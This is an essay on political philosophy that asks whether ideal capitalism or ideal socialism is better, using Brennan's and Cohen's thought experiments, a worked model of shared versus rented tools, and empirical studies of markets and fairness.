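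Gilabert's other requirement is that both societies be judged by the same principles. Cohen uses two and Brennan five. Both lists include community and some support for people in need, but Brennan rejects equality of opportunity and accepts that some villagers may be ten thousand times richer than others. Suppose that a decent life costs 20,000 a year, and that every household in the camp has 28,000, while the poorest in the village has 30,000 and the richest 300 million. The village does slightly better if the test is whether the worst-off live decently, but the camp does much better if the test is whether children start with similar chances. If each author uses his own principles, each can conclude that his own society is better, and the comparison shows only that they disagree about principles. Even people who share a list may weigh its principles differently, for example because some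 care more about democracy and others about economic liberty. In *Socialism versus Capitalism, Ideally Speaking*, Shnayderman (2021) uses the dispute to ask how to evaluate the moral attractiveness of ideal theories.

Gilabert then turns to the claim that ideal capitalism is better. Brennan defines capitalism by private ownership of the means of production, markets and extensive economic liberties. The benefits of markets do not favour capitalism over market socialism, so the dispute is mainly about ownership. Brennan concedes that kind socialists would let Minnie use tools for her own projects, but he thinks she would be better off with a right to them. Gilabert cannot see why, since a socialist society could let her control and run a workshop, with limits on selling it or passing it on. He adds that if Minnie needs a right to do what her neighbours would let her do anyway, poor villagers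 can also ask for a right to the help that their neighbours would give them anyway.

His argument about scarcity is the most persuasive. If there were more than enough workshops, anyone could use one whenever they liked under either system. If there is only one and two people want it, somebody has to give way. Socialists are more likely to make the two share it and ask each other's permission, while capitalists are more likely to let one own it and accept that the other may go without. Everyone else has to ask Minnie before using her workshop because she is free to use it without asking them.

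Socialist control does not give every project pursuer what ownership would. A thirty-year lease would protect an orchard about as well as ownership does, but it would not satisfy a farmer whose life's project is to build up a farm and leave it to her daughter. Equality of opportunity also matters most in such cases, because the daughter would be in the same position as Morgan with his father's pond. Much of the dispute between the two ideals is therefore about inheritance, and the stories of the camp and the village do not settle it.

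Gilabert concludes that the two ideals are closer than they look, since both can mix private and collective property, and that the larger differences are between feasible societies. Brennan's villagers may be too good-hearted to exploit the weak, but in actual capitalist societies the rich often do, and people without property have to take orders from an employer. This is a serious objection to using the village to defend a feasible capitalism. It does not show that a feasible socialism would do better, and Gilabert says only that the possibility is worth exploring.

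### Is Cohen's socialism a form of capitalism?

Joshi thinks Brennan concedes too much by treating Cohen's camping trip as an ideal that could be realised. Joshi grants Cohen's two principles and assumes that everyone has perfect motives, then asks how a whole society of such people would run its economy.

Suppose first that they do without markets and live in communes. In one commune of 100 people, 20 farm and the rest build, clean and make repairs. Morgan is a superb ploughman, but the cleaners don't know this, and they enjoy his jokes so much that they honestly think he would be most useful with them. They outvote the farmers, and the harvest suffers. The problem is worse between communes. Suppose a hundred steel communes make 1,000 units in all and receive orders for 2,000. If they allocate the steel by lottery, it may not go where people need it most. If they ask each customer to rate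 the urgency of its order from one to five, most will honestly answer five, because they know only their own needs. In a market, when an Australian mine breaks down, the price of iron rises and a builder in Brazil uses less of it, even if she has never heard of the mine. Friedrich Hayek made this argument about prices in 1945, and Joshi's examples show that it holds even when people have good motives.

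Joshi goes further and calls socialism without markets incoherent. He allows that an all-knowing supercomputer could tell everyone what to make and where to send it, but he thinks that people who merely followed its instructions would no longer be cooperating in the way that socialists value. This is too strong. Members of an orchestra cooperate even though they play the notes in front of them. A society could also vote on what it wanted from its economy and leave the scheduling to a machine. Joshi has shown that socialism without markets would be extremely hard to run, even for perfect people, but not that it is incoherent.

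If the society does have markets, Joshi argues, people with perfect motives would not need taxes to equalise incomes. High earners would give their money away until Cohen's principles were satisfied, perhaps through a large charity that tracked who had received what. Capitalism allows this, so Cohen's ideal is capitalism with exceptionally generous owners. Cohen could add compulsory taxes in case some people were selfish, but his argument depends on ignoring selfishness. Compulsion would also make the camping trip less appealing. Joshi imagines Harry as an enforcer who breaks the kneecaps of anyone who slacks off, and doubts that many people would want to camp with him, even if nobody ever slacked off.

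The argument depends on defining capitalism as a system of rights to control things, however people use them. Gilabert defines socialism as democratic control of most of the means of production, and by that definition a society of generous private owners is not socialist. He also thinks it is better for people to have a right to what they need than to depend on a rich person's goodwill. But in a society of perfect people, the rich never refuse to help, so the only difference is that they have a legal power to refuse, which nobody uses. Joshi has shown how little separates the two ideals, but this does not favor either one. A society with Brennan's laws and Cohen's distribution of income could reasonably be called capitalist or socialist.

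Unselfish people would probably need taxes too. Suppose that 1,000 kind villagers want to build a clinic that costs 500,000. If each gives whatever seems right, they may raise 250,000 or 1,000,000. They would do better to adopt a rule that everyone pays 500. This rule is much like a tax, but it needs no penalties, because the villagers are willing to pay and only need to know how much.

### What perfect people leave out

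Hall doubts that societies of perfect people can show us how to live. He illustrates this with a third story, in which three perfectly moral graduates, Boris, Priya and James, want to rent a flat for 9 pounds a month. Each earns 5 pounds, and Boris and Priya each receive another 10 from their poker winnings. James's religious family forbade gambling, so he wrote poetry instead. After rent, a person needs 2 pounds for a decent life and 4 for a good chance of a flourishing one.

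The flatmates could split the rent equally, leaving James with 2 and the others with 12 each. Boris and Priya could instead pay 4 each and James 1, leaving him with 4 and them with 11 each, with or without requiring him to do all the housework. Or all three could pool their income and share the 26 left after rent according to need. Hall thinks perfect flatmates would charge James less rent and not ask him to do the housework, because an equal split would leave him too little for a flourishing life and making him do the housework would harm their relations. James might refuse to pool the money, because he takes responsibility for his own choices and does not want to live on his friends' winnings.

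Hall does not believe that his story proves social democracy right, even though it looks like an argument for that system, in which everyone has enough and nobody is subservient to anyone else. He thinks socialist rules suit a camping trip, capitalist rules may suit a cartoon village, and social democratic rules suit a shared flat. An inventive author can build a setting that makes almost any set of principles look good, provided everyone in it is happy to follow them.

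This is a strong objection to deriving the rules for a whole society from a single story, but perfect people could still have common principles. Campers and flatmates could share a principle such as "meet one another's needs in ways that suit your relationship" and still act differently because their relationships differ. The objection does show that a fair comparison needs more than equally good people. Campers go home after a week. Miriam Ronzoni also notes, in a passage that Hall quotes, that they make the trip's communal values their central goal, whereas members of a society have to balance those values against other goals. Cohen's and Brennan's societies would have to be equally large, last equally long and have equal resources before we could learn about ownership from a difference between them.

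Brennan's like-with-like rule therefore holds, in a stricter form than he gave it, but his claim that ideal capitalism is better than ideal socialism fails. The freedom to form communes does not make a society best, people in either society could be as kind as the villagers, and a socialist society could protect most projects almost as well. There is still a good argument that any ideal society should leave people secure control over some of the things their projects need.

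Hall's other objection is that both authors leave out politics, which involves using power to settle disputes. Brennan says that the villagers don't need political institutions, because they know what justice requires and are always willing to do it. But as Jacob Levy and Gregory Kavka have argued, morally perfect people could still disagree in good faith. Suppose a stream can either turn Clarabelle's mill or water the orchard that supplies the school, and the villagers disagree about which would do more good. If the stream is private property, its owner decides, but if it is common property, all the villagers have to decide, probably by a vote. The two systems could therefore send the water to different places, so choosing between them requires a view about who should decide when good people disagree.

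## What happens to the comparison when institutions only partly shape people?

Under the like-with-like rule, the people in Cohen's camp and Brennan's village are equally kind, but if ownership itself makes people more or less kind, the comparison misses that effect. A fair comparison of two schools, for example, starts with similar pupils but does not assume that they know equally much when they leave, because what they learn is part of what is being compared.

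### What people do where the rules leave them free

No set of rules settles everything people do. Suppose the 50 households on a street jointly own a shed of garden tools. The rules let anyone borrow a tool but require her to return it by Sunday evening. A neighbour who returns a muddy spade with a cracked handle on Sunday afternoon has complied fully. On the next street, a shopkeeper rents out her own tools, and her contracts don't require customers to warn her about a loose blade. To say which arrangement is better, we have to assume something about how people treat the tools.

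As Shnayderman describes Brennan's method, Brennan assumes that people behave ideally wherever a theory's principles leave their behaviour open, so everyone on both streets cleans the spades and reports the loose blades. This keeps us from blaming a system of property for faults that people would have under any system, but it also makes the rules matter much less. A street with hardly any rules about tools will do nearly as well as a street with the best rules, since its residents only need to agree on such things as which evening to return the tools. According to *Robust Political Economy and the Priority of Markets*, there would be little reason to favour one institution over another in ideal conditions. If so, assuming ideal behaviour is a poor way to choose between socialism and capitalism.

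Shnayderman proposes to assume instead that people follow the principles and otherwise behave as real people would while following them. Every tool then comes back by Sunday, but many come back dirty. The comparison is still ideal in the sense of full compliance, and each arrangement now gets the blame for what goes wrong in the areas it leaves open. (He also thinks that Brennan has not shown ideal capitalism to be better even if people do behave ideally in those areas.)

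Shnayderman's test depends on what counts as a principle. One of Brennan's five principles is beneficence, which rules out ordinary selfishness, so villagers who comply with it will clean the spade. Cohen's principle of community does the same for the campers, because it requires them to care about one another. An author could therefore pass the test by writing kindness into the principles. The test is more useful if the principles include only what a rule could require and other people could check, such as returning a spade or paying a tax.

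The comparison also depends on which real people we mean. People who have always rented their tools may treat a shared spade differently from people who grew up with a shared shed. For people as they are today, we hold motives fixed, but for people who have long lived under an arrangement, we have to assume the ethos it tends to foster, which may differ between the two streets.

Cohen's critique of Rawls is one reason to include the ethos. Rawls applies his principles of justice to the basic structure of society, so a surgeon who holds out for a higher fee does not violate them. In *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), Cohen objects that Rawls concentrates on the basic structure because it affects people's lives profoundly and from the start, but customs do this too. The law may give husbands and wives equal rights while custom leaves wives with nearly all the housework. If the basic structure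 includes only laws, Rawls leaves out something that matters for the same reason. If it also includes customs, he has to judge people's everyday choices, because customs consist of them. Rawls's own list of basic institutions includes the monogamous family, which makes it hard for him to exclude customs.

Gilabert uses this critique to defend Cohen against Brennan, who thinks that a description of a social system should cover its formal institutions and not people's motives. Gilabert replies that Cohen counts the dominant ethos as part of a society, so it is properly considered when judging how just the society is. But a society may need a certain ethos to be just and yet have no institutions that would produce it. Cohen's critique supports including the ethos in the comparison, but it does not show which ethos to expect.

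Gilabert's remark that the camping trip brings out the better side of ordinary psychology is closer to a prediction, since he thinks that social designs in general differ in which tendencies they bring out. This is plausible, since most people behave differently at a family dinner and at a car auction. But it could favour either street. Neighbours who share a shed may get into the habit of looking after shared things, or they may learn to leave the upkeep to others.

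### A worked example

A small model with fictitious numbers shows how much depends on this. Let c stand for cooperativeness, or how far people do helpful things that no rule requires, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shared shed, arrangement A, is worth 100c to its street, and the rental shop, arrangement B, is worth 40 + 50c. If c is 0, nobody looks after the shared tools, so they rust and A is worth nothing. B is still worth 40 because the shopkeeper loses money when her tools break. Considerate customers help her too, but B depends on cooperativeness less than A does.

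If everyone is fully cooperative, A scores 100 and B scores 90. If c is 0.5 on both streets, A scores 50 and B scores 65. When people are equally cooperative on both streets, A is better only if c is above 0.8.

Now suppose that institutions shape people to some extent. Let s be the share of people's cooperativeness that depends on the arrangement they live under, while the rest stays at its present level of 0.5. If s is 0, their motives are fixed. If s is 1, they become whatever the arrangement tends to make them, which is hard to imagine for human beings but perhaps less so for AI agents whose dispositions are a product of training. Suppose that the shared shed, at full strength, would make people completely cooperative, while the rental shop would only raise c to 0.6. Then:

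- under A, c = 0.5 + 0.5s, so A is worth 100(0.5 + 0.5s) = 50 + 50s
- under B, c = 0.5 + 0.1s, so B is worth 40 + 50(0.5 + 0.1s) = 65 + 5s.

The two are equal when 45s = 15, so s = 1/3. B is better if institutions shape people less than this, and A if they shape people more.

The rental shop might make people less cooperative, for instance because customers feel they have paid for the right to be careless. If it lowers c to 0.3 at full strength, then c = 0.5 − 0.2s, B is worth 65 − 10s, and A overtakes B at s = 0.25. Or the shop might make people more cooperative, by as much as the shed does, because a shopkeeper and her customers both gain from a good reputation. Then c = 0.5 + 0.5s on both streets, B is worth 65 + 25s, and A overtakes it only at s = 0.6.

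| s | A | B, if renting helps slightly | B, if renting erodes cooperation | B, if renting helps as much as sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| 1/4 | 62.5 | 66.3 | 62.5 | 71.3 |
| 1/3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 73.3 |
| 0.6 | 80 | 68 | 59 | 80 |
| 1 | 100 | 70 | 55 | 90 |

The right choice depends on s and on the direction in which each arrangement changes people, so neither the comparison between fully ideal societies, which favours A, nor the comparison with fixed motives, which favours B, is enough to settle it. The fully ideal comparison can also misstate the size of A's advantage. With perfect people on both streets, A leads by 10. If institutions shape people completely and renting helps slightly, A leads by 30, because people on the street with the shop are never more than 60 per cent cooperative, whereas the fully ideal comparison assumes they are perfect.

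The model also shows a gap in one of Brennan's arguments. In Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Social Justice* (2014), he considers a dispute between Cohen and David Schmidtz, a philosopher who thinks that what justice requires of me may change if other people won't do their part. Brennan doubts we have to settle it. If Cohen's kind of ideal theory is silly, he writes, Schmidtz is right and we should have some form of capitalism. If it isn't, we have to compare ideal societies, and Brennan thinks capitalism wins that comparison too.

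An arrangement can win both of Brennan's comparisons and still be the worse choice, because both leave out the possibility that the two systems would produce different people. Suppose the rental shop is worth 55 + 50c instead of 40 + 50c. It wins by 105 to 100 if everyone is perfect, and by 80 to 50 if c is fixed at 0.5. But if renting would raise c to at most 0.6, the shop is worth 80 + 5s, and the shared shed overtakes it at s = 2/3.

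Sharing may not win even when institutions have a large effect on people. If the shared shed would raise c only to 0.7 at full strength, A is worth 50 + 20s. With the original figures for a shop that helps slightly, A then catches up with B only at s = 1. An advocate of sharing needs evidence both that institutions change people and that sharing in particular makes them much more cooperative. Several research groups have looked for such effects, but mostly for those of markets.

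### Do markets make people less fair?

The broadest evidence suggests that they may do the opposite. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues studied 2,148 people in 15 populations, including foragers, herders, farmers, fishers and wage workers. They measured each community's dependence on markets by the share of calories its people bought rather than grew, hunted or fished. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, bought none of their food, while participants in Accra and Missouri bought all of it.

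The researchers' simplest test was the Dictator Game. One player receives a sum equal to a day's local wage and decides how much of it to give to an anonymous second player, who has no say. A purely selfish player would give nothing. Average gifts ranged from 26 to 47 per cent across the populations. Communities that bought more of their food tended to give more, with gifts rising by about 3.4 percentage points for every additional 20 percentage points of calories bought. This held after the researchers allowed for age, sex, education, income, wealth, household size and community size.

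They found a weaker but similar pattern in two games with punishment. In the Ultimatum Game, the second player can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. In the Third-Party Punishment Game, an observer can give up part of her own money to make the first player lose three times as much. The same difference in purchased food was associated with offers about 2 percentage points higher in each game. A generous offer in these games may be partly a precaution against punishment, so the Dictator Game is better evidence about motives.

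Later work has added some support. *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism* reports that two separate projects found the pattern across a total of 24 societies. The same review describes research on 57 Ethiopian communities whose members' customary rights tie them to their land, and concludes that the link there probably isn't explained by people who are already fair moving to places with markets. Markets may still spread most easily where people already treat strangers fairly. Henrich and colleagues think that fair norms and markets developed together, so they expect some influence in both directions.

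These results make it less likely that markets erode fairness towards strangers. But a low gift to a stranger does not show that someone is ungenerous to her friends and neighbours. Henrich and colleagues made the players anonymous to find out how people treat outsiders with whom they have no lasting relationship, whereas Cohen's campers know one another. Markets could make people fairer to strangers and less willing to share with neighbours, and the Dictator Game would detect only the improvement. The study also compares buying food with producing it at home, not private with common ownership. And markets are not the only route to fairness. The Au and the Sursurunga of New Guinea made relatively high offers, although the Au bought only about 1 per cent of their calories and the Sursurunga 24 per cent.

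Stories about whole peoples becoming selfish also deserve some suspicion. Scholars have often used the Ik of Uganda as an example of how culture can make people selfish, after the anthropologist Colin Turnbull portrayed them that way. *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda* found that their gifts in Dictator Games were within the normal range for other societies. They gave significantly more when told that the recipient was needy and also reminded of supernatural punishment, though neither prompt had a clear effect on its own. The sample was small and not random, but the result is enough to make the Ik a bad example of cultural selfishness.

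The best-known evidence that markets do harm is a laboratory experiment in Falk and Szech's *Morals and Markets* (2013), which gave students a choice between money and the life of a mouse. The mice were left over from animal experiments, and the laboratory would have killed them unless a participant chose to save them. In one condition, each person decided alone, and only once, whether to take 10 euros and let a mouse die. In another, which ran for ten rounds, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split 20 euros, and a mouse died if they reached a deal. Of those deciding alone, 46.0 per cent were willing to let the mouse die for 10 euros. Of the sellers, 72.2 per cent accepted that amount or less at least once.

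Besides the presence of a market, the two conditions differ in the number of chances to act, since one group made a single decision and the other had ten opportunities to accept a deal. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, varied these two factors separately. They replaced the mouse with a donation of 60 Swiss francs, about the cost of an operation for a leprosy patient in India. People could either take extra money for themselves or let the donation go ahead. Participants saw this as a moral matter. When the researchers asked a separate group of 62 people how most others would rate taking the money, 61 said most people would call it somewhat or very unacceptable.

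The table below gives the share of people in each condition who would give up the donation for 10 francs or less. For those who had ten rounds, it uses the lowest amount they would accept in any round.

| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Deciding alone** | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| **Bargaining** | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Falk and Szech had compared the top left corner with the bottom right, the same kind of mistake Cohen made when he compared a kind camp with a greedy market. Bartling and colleagues found almost the same difference between those two corners. But when they compared people who had the same number of rounds, bargaining made little or no difference. The remaining gap of 5 percentage points after ten rounds could easily have been due to chance. It shrank to half a point when they used each person's middle price instead of the lowest one, with shares of 57.1 per cent for deciding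 alone and 56.6 per cent for bargaining.

Repetition seems to matter because it gives people more chances to lapse. About 40 per cent of those who decided alone in ten rounds named the same price every time, and they were no more willing to give up the donation than people who decided once. Of the others, 89.5 per cent accepted 10 francs or less in at least one round, but only 42.1 per cent did so in every round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people may feel that a good choice in one round permits a worse one in another, although they did not design the experiment to test this.

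Their study removes most of the support that the mouse experiment gave to the idea that markets corrupt people, but it does not show that markets are harmless. With about 100 decision-makers in each condition, it could easily miss a true difference of 10 percentage points. Bartling and colleagues say the general question is still open. They also kept Falk and Szech's idea of a market, in which two people bargain over a fixed sum. Breyer and Weimann (2013), in *Of Morals, Markets and Mice*, reject Falk and Szech's interpretation altogether and think the mouse results support the opposite conclusion.

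Both experiments also measure what people do during a session, not what sort of people they become. Legal Planet's *On our reading list* (2013) objects that talk of markets "eroding" morals implies a lasting change in how people think or act, which the mouse experiment could not detect. A seller who let a mouse die may be just as kind the next day as she was before. Legal Planet also reports Falk and Szech's caution that their experiments may underestimate the effect of markets, because even the condition in which people decided alone focused them on money. In the tool shed example, these experiments test whether someone is less careful with a spade while she is renting it. An arrangement that shapes her ethos would also affect how she treats a spade that a friend lends her.

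### How quickly do people change?

Germany provides evidence over a much longer period. East Germans lived under communism for about four decades while West Germans lived under capitalism, and the two have shared one system since 1990. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-bye Lenin (or not?)*, used this history to study whether an economic system changes what people want from the state. In a large household survey about who should be responsible for people's financial security, for example when they were ill, old or out of work, East Germans were more likely than West Germans to name the state. The difference was especially large among older people, who had lived under communism for longer.

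Self-interest explained about a third of the difference, because the East had become poorer and now gained from redistribution, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of the research, *The Effects of Communism on Popular Preferences* (2006). East Germans were also more likely to believe that social conditions, rather than individual effort, determine how well people do. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that East and West Germans would take one or two generations to converge, or about 20 to 40 years.

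That estimate now looks optimistic. In 1997, East Germans were between 15 and 18 percentage points more likely than West Germans to give the state responsibility, depending on the kind of need the survey asked about. The gap narrowed quickly over the next five years but much more slowly between 2002 and 2017, when most of the narrowing came from younger people replacing older ones rather than from individuals changing their minds. People born after reunification to East German parents still favour state responsibility more than those born to West German parents, wherever they now live. The ethos of a system can apparently outlast the system by decades, partly because parents pass it on to their children.

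Some economists doubt that the division of Germany was a clean experiment. The two regions differed in some ways before the division, and many people left the East before the border closed in 1961. Those who left may have liked the state least, in which case some of the later difference reflects who stayed. The larger difference among older people is some evidence that communism itself had an effect, since they had lived under it the longest.

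Wanting the state to provide is also different from being cooperative. Someone may favour generous state pensions because she worries about poor pensioners, or because she would rather not look after her own parents. The German survey therefore does not show whether communism made people more likely to clean a shared spade. It does show that an arrangement's effect on people may take a long time to appear and to fade. Suppose the street with the rental shop switched to a shared shed, and s then rose steadily from 0 to 0.5 over 40 years. On the first set of figures in the worked example, the shed would be worse than the shop for about 27 years before becoming better, so someone who judged the change after a decade would conclude that it had failed.

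People can also change much faster than this, and in an unintended direction. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa where some parents collected their children late, so that a teacher had to stay behind. After four weeks of observation, they had six centres introduce a small fine for parents who were more than ten minutes late. If parents had cared only about money, the fine should have reduced lateness at least a little. Instead, lateness at these centres rose over the following weeks to about twice its earlier level, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. There was no such change at the other four centres.

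A common explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, but once there was a fine, they felt they were paying for a service. If so, the rule weakened the motive it was meant to support. But Gneezy and Rustichini also consider that parents may have feared a more serious response to lateness, and learned from the small fine that the centre planned nothing worse. In that case the fine changed their expectations but not their motives. The study also lasted only 20 weeks, and a large enough fine would surely have reduced lateness. Still, the result is a warning against treating c as fixed when designing rules, since a street that fined people for muddy spades might end up with more of them.

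### Why the evidence gives no single value of s

Henrich and colleagues report that differences in market dependence account for 52 per cent of the variation in average Dictator Game gifts between their populations. This figure describes how closely two averages go together in 15 places, and averaging hides most of the large differences between people in the same community. When the same researchers tried to predict what individuals would give, market dependence, religion and seven other characteristics together accounted for only about 10 per cent of the variation. Neither percentage measures how much a person would change if she moved to a different system, so neither can be put straight into the model.

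Better data on markets alone would not remove a more basic difficulty. Suppose researchers measured c perfectly and found that introducing a rental shop raised it from 0.5 to 0.55. Institutions might have a large effect (s = 0.5), but renting could never raise c above 0.6. Or institutions might have a small effect (s = 0.1), and renting pushes people towards complete cooperativeness. The rental shop is worth 67.5 in both cases. If a shared shed pushes people towards complete cooperativeness, it is worth 75 in the first case and 55 in the second. The shed is therefore better in the first case and the rental shop in the second, and researchers could tell which case holds only with evidence about people who share.

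The existing studies contain little evidence of this kind. They compare purchased with home-produced food, bargaining with deciding alone, a fine with no fine, and two German states that differed in their politics as well as their property laws. They measure outcomes as different as gifts to strangers and opinions about pensions. There may also be no single value of s, since an arrangement could strongly affect how people treat shared property but hardly affect whether they pay their taxes, or shape children much more than adults.

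Choosing between the two streets doesn't require knowing s, because the choice depends on how cooperative people would actually be under each arrangement. With the original figures, the shared shed is better whenever c under sharing exceeds 0.4 plus half of c under renting. If c under renting is 0.5, c under sharing must exceed 0.65. If renting lowers c to 0.3, the threshold falls to 0.55. An advocate of sharing can therefore ask whether people would become cooperative enough without first settling how much of human character depends on institutions.

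A city could investigate this by setting up sheds on some streets and shops on others, then counting how many tools come back clean over several years. It would have to choose the streets at random. If residents volunteered for the sheds, those streets would probably have had more cooperative people from the start, and their clean tools would be little evidence of how sharing affects everyone else.

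## Can a partly ideal arrangement rank above a fully ideal one?

In the model of the two streets, both arrangements did better with fully cooperative people than with ordinary ones. This may not hold for every arrangement, since some people would prefer a flawed society to a perfect one. They may admire independent courts and bills of rights, which a perfect society would hardly need, or think that people could not show courage in a life without danger.

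The preference for a partly ideal arrangement could rest on any of three claims. The first is that the same arrangement can be better with ordinary people than with perfect ones, which is false on one definition of "fully ideal" and doubtful on another. The second, which is true, is that one arrangement with ordinary people can be better than a different arrangement with perfect people. The third is that institutions such as courts are better in a partly ideal society. They do more good there, but this does not make the society better.

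### The same arrangement with better people

Call each combination of people and detailed rules a version of an arrangement. A short argument then counts against the claim about a single arrangement:

1. One standard ranks all the versions.
2. The fully ideal version is the best of a set of versions.
3. That set includes the version with ordinary people.

The version with ordinary people therefore cannot rank above the fully ideal one, but whether it ranks below depends on what "best" means in the second premise. Gilabert distinguishes the best option, which is better than every alternative, from a maximally good one, which is merely no worse than any other. Zanitelli (2016), in *Institutional Perfection or Improvement of Imperfect Institutions?*, adds that two regimes may be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If "best" means only maximally good, the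 two versions could be equally good or incomparable.

Tax inspectors, which a country of honest taxpayers can do without, show how this works. The values are invented.

| | Honest people | Ordinary people |
|---|---|---|
| **No inspectors** | 100 | 50 |
| **Inspectors** | 90 | 75 |

Ordinary people do best with inspectors, and would lose 25 points by copying the honest country's rules. But both of their scores are below 100. The theorem of the second best is about partial steps towards an ideal, and it does not show that such steps beat the full ideal.

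Kinder people can make an arrangement worse. Suppose a defence lawyer is too gentle to press a frightened witness who is lying, so an innocent man goes to prison. A ruder lawyer would have got him acquitted. But a morally perfect lawyer would also have pressed the witness, because perfect people can do anything ordinary people do and would do it when it was right.

They might not know when it was right, since honest people can misjudge each other's abilities, as Joshi's communards did. Ordinary people who knew more could then do better than perfect people who knew less, so a fair test gives both groups the same knowledge. The philosopher Charles Mills listed idealised knowledge and strict compliance as separate marks of ideal theory. Brännmark builds on that list in *Ideal Theory in Social Ontology as Ideology* (2025) to argue that theories form a continuum from strongly ideal to strongly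 non-ideal. The argument from inclusion covers the whole continuum if the set includes every point on it.

An opponent has to reject one of the premises. She could reject the first by using one standard to define perfection and another to rank societies. For example, she might call people perfect if they never lie, but rank societies by how many lives their members save. Some lies save lives, so a society of occasional liars could rank above a society of perfect people, but only because the two standards differ.

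She would do better to challenge the third premise. She can say that "fully ideal" means the best society of morally flawless people. This excludes the version with ordinary people, which could be better if flawless people would have to go without something valuable.

### Ordinary people under better rules

Now take two different arrangements, X and Y, again with invented values.

| | Perfect people | Realistic people |
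|---|---|---|
| **X** | 95 | 70 |
| **Y** | 65 | 40 |

X with realistic people scores 70, while fully ideal Y, with perfect people, scores 65. This comparison breaks the like-with-like rule, but it is fair because X scores higher despite having worse people. If better people never make either arrangement worse, X must also win both like-with-like comparisons, because perfect people would not lower X's score and realistic people would not raise Y's.

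Comparing fully ideal X with realistic Y doesn't show which is better, even though X wins by 95 to 40. Suppose Y were worth 99 with perfect people and 74 with realistic ones. Y would be better than X in both columns, but fully ideal X would still beat realistic Y by 95 to 74. Brennan, quoted in Mises Wire, calls it "not that interesting" when an idealised regime beats a realistic rival of another type. He is right about that case, but it is much more interesting when a realistic regime beats an idealised rival.

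The law that assigns jobs by caste is a plausible Y. Perfect people under this law would treat sweepers with courtesy and pay them well, but a sweeper's daughter with a gift for medicine would still become a sweeper. Under open competition, ordinary employers would sometimes favour their friends' children, but she would have some chance of becoming a doctor. Someone who cares a lot about such chances could reasonably prefer open competition among ordinary people to a caste system among perfect ones.

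Perfect people would probably repeal the caste law, but then they would no longer be living under Y. "Fully ideal Y" means only that Y has the best possible people. Its rules are still bad, so it is not a full utopia, and the example does not show that a partly ideal state can rank above one. Open competition with perfect people would be better than either.

It is also hard to establish that a partly ideal arrangement ranks above a fully ideal one. If the original values for X and Y could each be wrong by 4 points in either direction, realistic X might be worth 66 and fully ideal Y 69, which would reverse the ranking. The method works best when the lower-ranked arrangement has a defect that good behaviour cannot remove, such as a caste system's limits on which careers people can enter. It is less likely to settle the dispute between socialism and capitalism, because kind people could remove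 many of the faults that each side finds in the other.

### What courts would do among perfect people

The claim about institutions goes back at least to David Hume, in *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals*. Hume first imagines that nature supplies everything anyone could want. Nobody would bother with property, because a person who lost something could take another just as good. He then supposes that goods are as scarce as they are now, but everyone cares as much about others as about himself. People would not mark boundaries between their fields or bind each other with promises. In both cases he calls justice, by which he mainly means the rules of property and contract, useless.

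Philosophers now use "the circumstances of justice" for the conditions under which such rules have a purpose. In *Of the origin of justice and property*, part of his earlier *Treatise*, Hume lists selfishness, limited generosity, and goods that are scarce and pass easily from one person to another. He thinks extreme need also suspends justice. He does not think it a crime for the survivors of a shipwreck to seize whatever will save them, whoever owned it before.

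If Hume is right, a court does more good where benevolence and goods are limited, just as a fire brigade does more good in a town of wooden houses than in a town of stone. Likewise, hiring the tax inspectors gains 25 points among ordinary people and loses 10 among honest ones. Judged by what it adds, the inspectorate therefore ranks higher in the partly ideal country, but the honest country is still better overall. Hume agrees about the society as a whole, saying that enough benevolence or abundance would replace justice with "much nobler virtues, and more valuable blessings".

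Which institutions are best also depends on the people they are for. Zanitelli defines a perfect regime as one that best realises some value under given conditions, so a change in human nature could make a different regime perfect. Hume considers a rule that gives the most property to the most virtuous people. He thinks it might work well if an infinitely intelligent being governed the world, but he expects it to destroy society if people applied it, because they cannot reliably judge merit and tend to overrate their own.

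A post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians applies similar reasoning to checks on power. If people in a society would abuse power, that makes the society less than perfectly just. A second chamber that blocks corrupt laws is valuable because some legislators are corrupt, and their corruption is a flaw in the society. Citizens who merely believed their legislators were perfect would still have reason to want checks, since they might be wrong.

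But even perfect people might need a court. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, imagines several people who each have a parent dying painfully of the same disease, with only one dose of the cure. Each wants the dose for her own parent. Nobody is at fault for wanting this, but they still need a just way to decide who gets it. Good-faith disagreement can create the same need, as it did over the villagers' stream.

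Estlund distinguishes between the conditions in which people need rules of justice, those in which such rules would emerge, and those in which the standard of justice applies. There are at least three ways to settle which parent gets the dose. People might follow a rule that carries penalties, or a convention that they keep to as long as most others do. Or everyone might want to do what is just, and so, for instance, draw lots and accept the result. In that last case nobody would need a rule or a court, but who got the medicine would still be a question of justice. Hume's argument shows at most that some people could do without the rules.

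Moral perfection doesn't guarantee even that. Estlund thinks people could be just and good without putting justice above everything else. A loving daughter who lost the draw might take the medicine anyway, so the others might still need penalties. Some readers will doubt that a morally perfect daughter would take it. Either way, someone would still have to decide cases, though there might be no trials for theft.

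Rawls describes a more unusual world in which justice really would have no role, an association of saints who all work selflessly for one end set by a common religion. Estlund agrees, but he points out that justice would not apply there because the saints have identical aims, which morally flawless people need not have.

Two other accounts of the circumstances of justice also do not include selfishness. *The Circumstances of Justice* describes them as a game with several stable outcomes, where somebody always gets less than she most wants. Suppose two friends want to eat together, but one prefers Thai food and the other Italian. They could choose either restaurant or a pub that is nobody's favourite, and wherever they went, neither would gain by leaving to eat alone. Generosity would not necessarily solve their problem, because each might insist on the other's favourite. Adam James Tebble,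 of King's College London, argues that justice would be necessary even among people who agreed about everything, because knowledge is spread across society and nobody can bring it all together.

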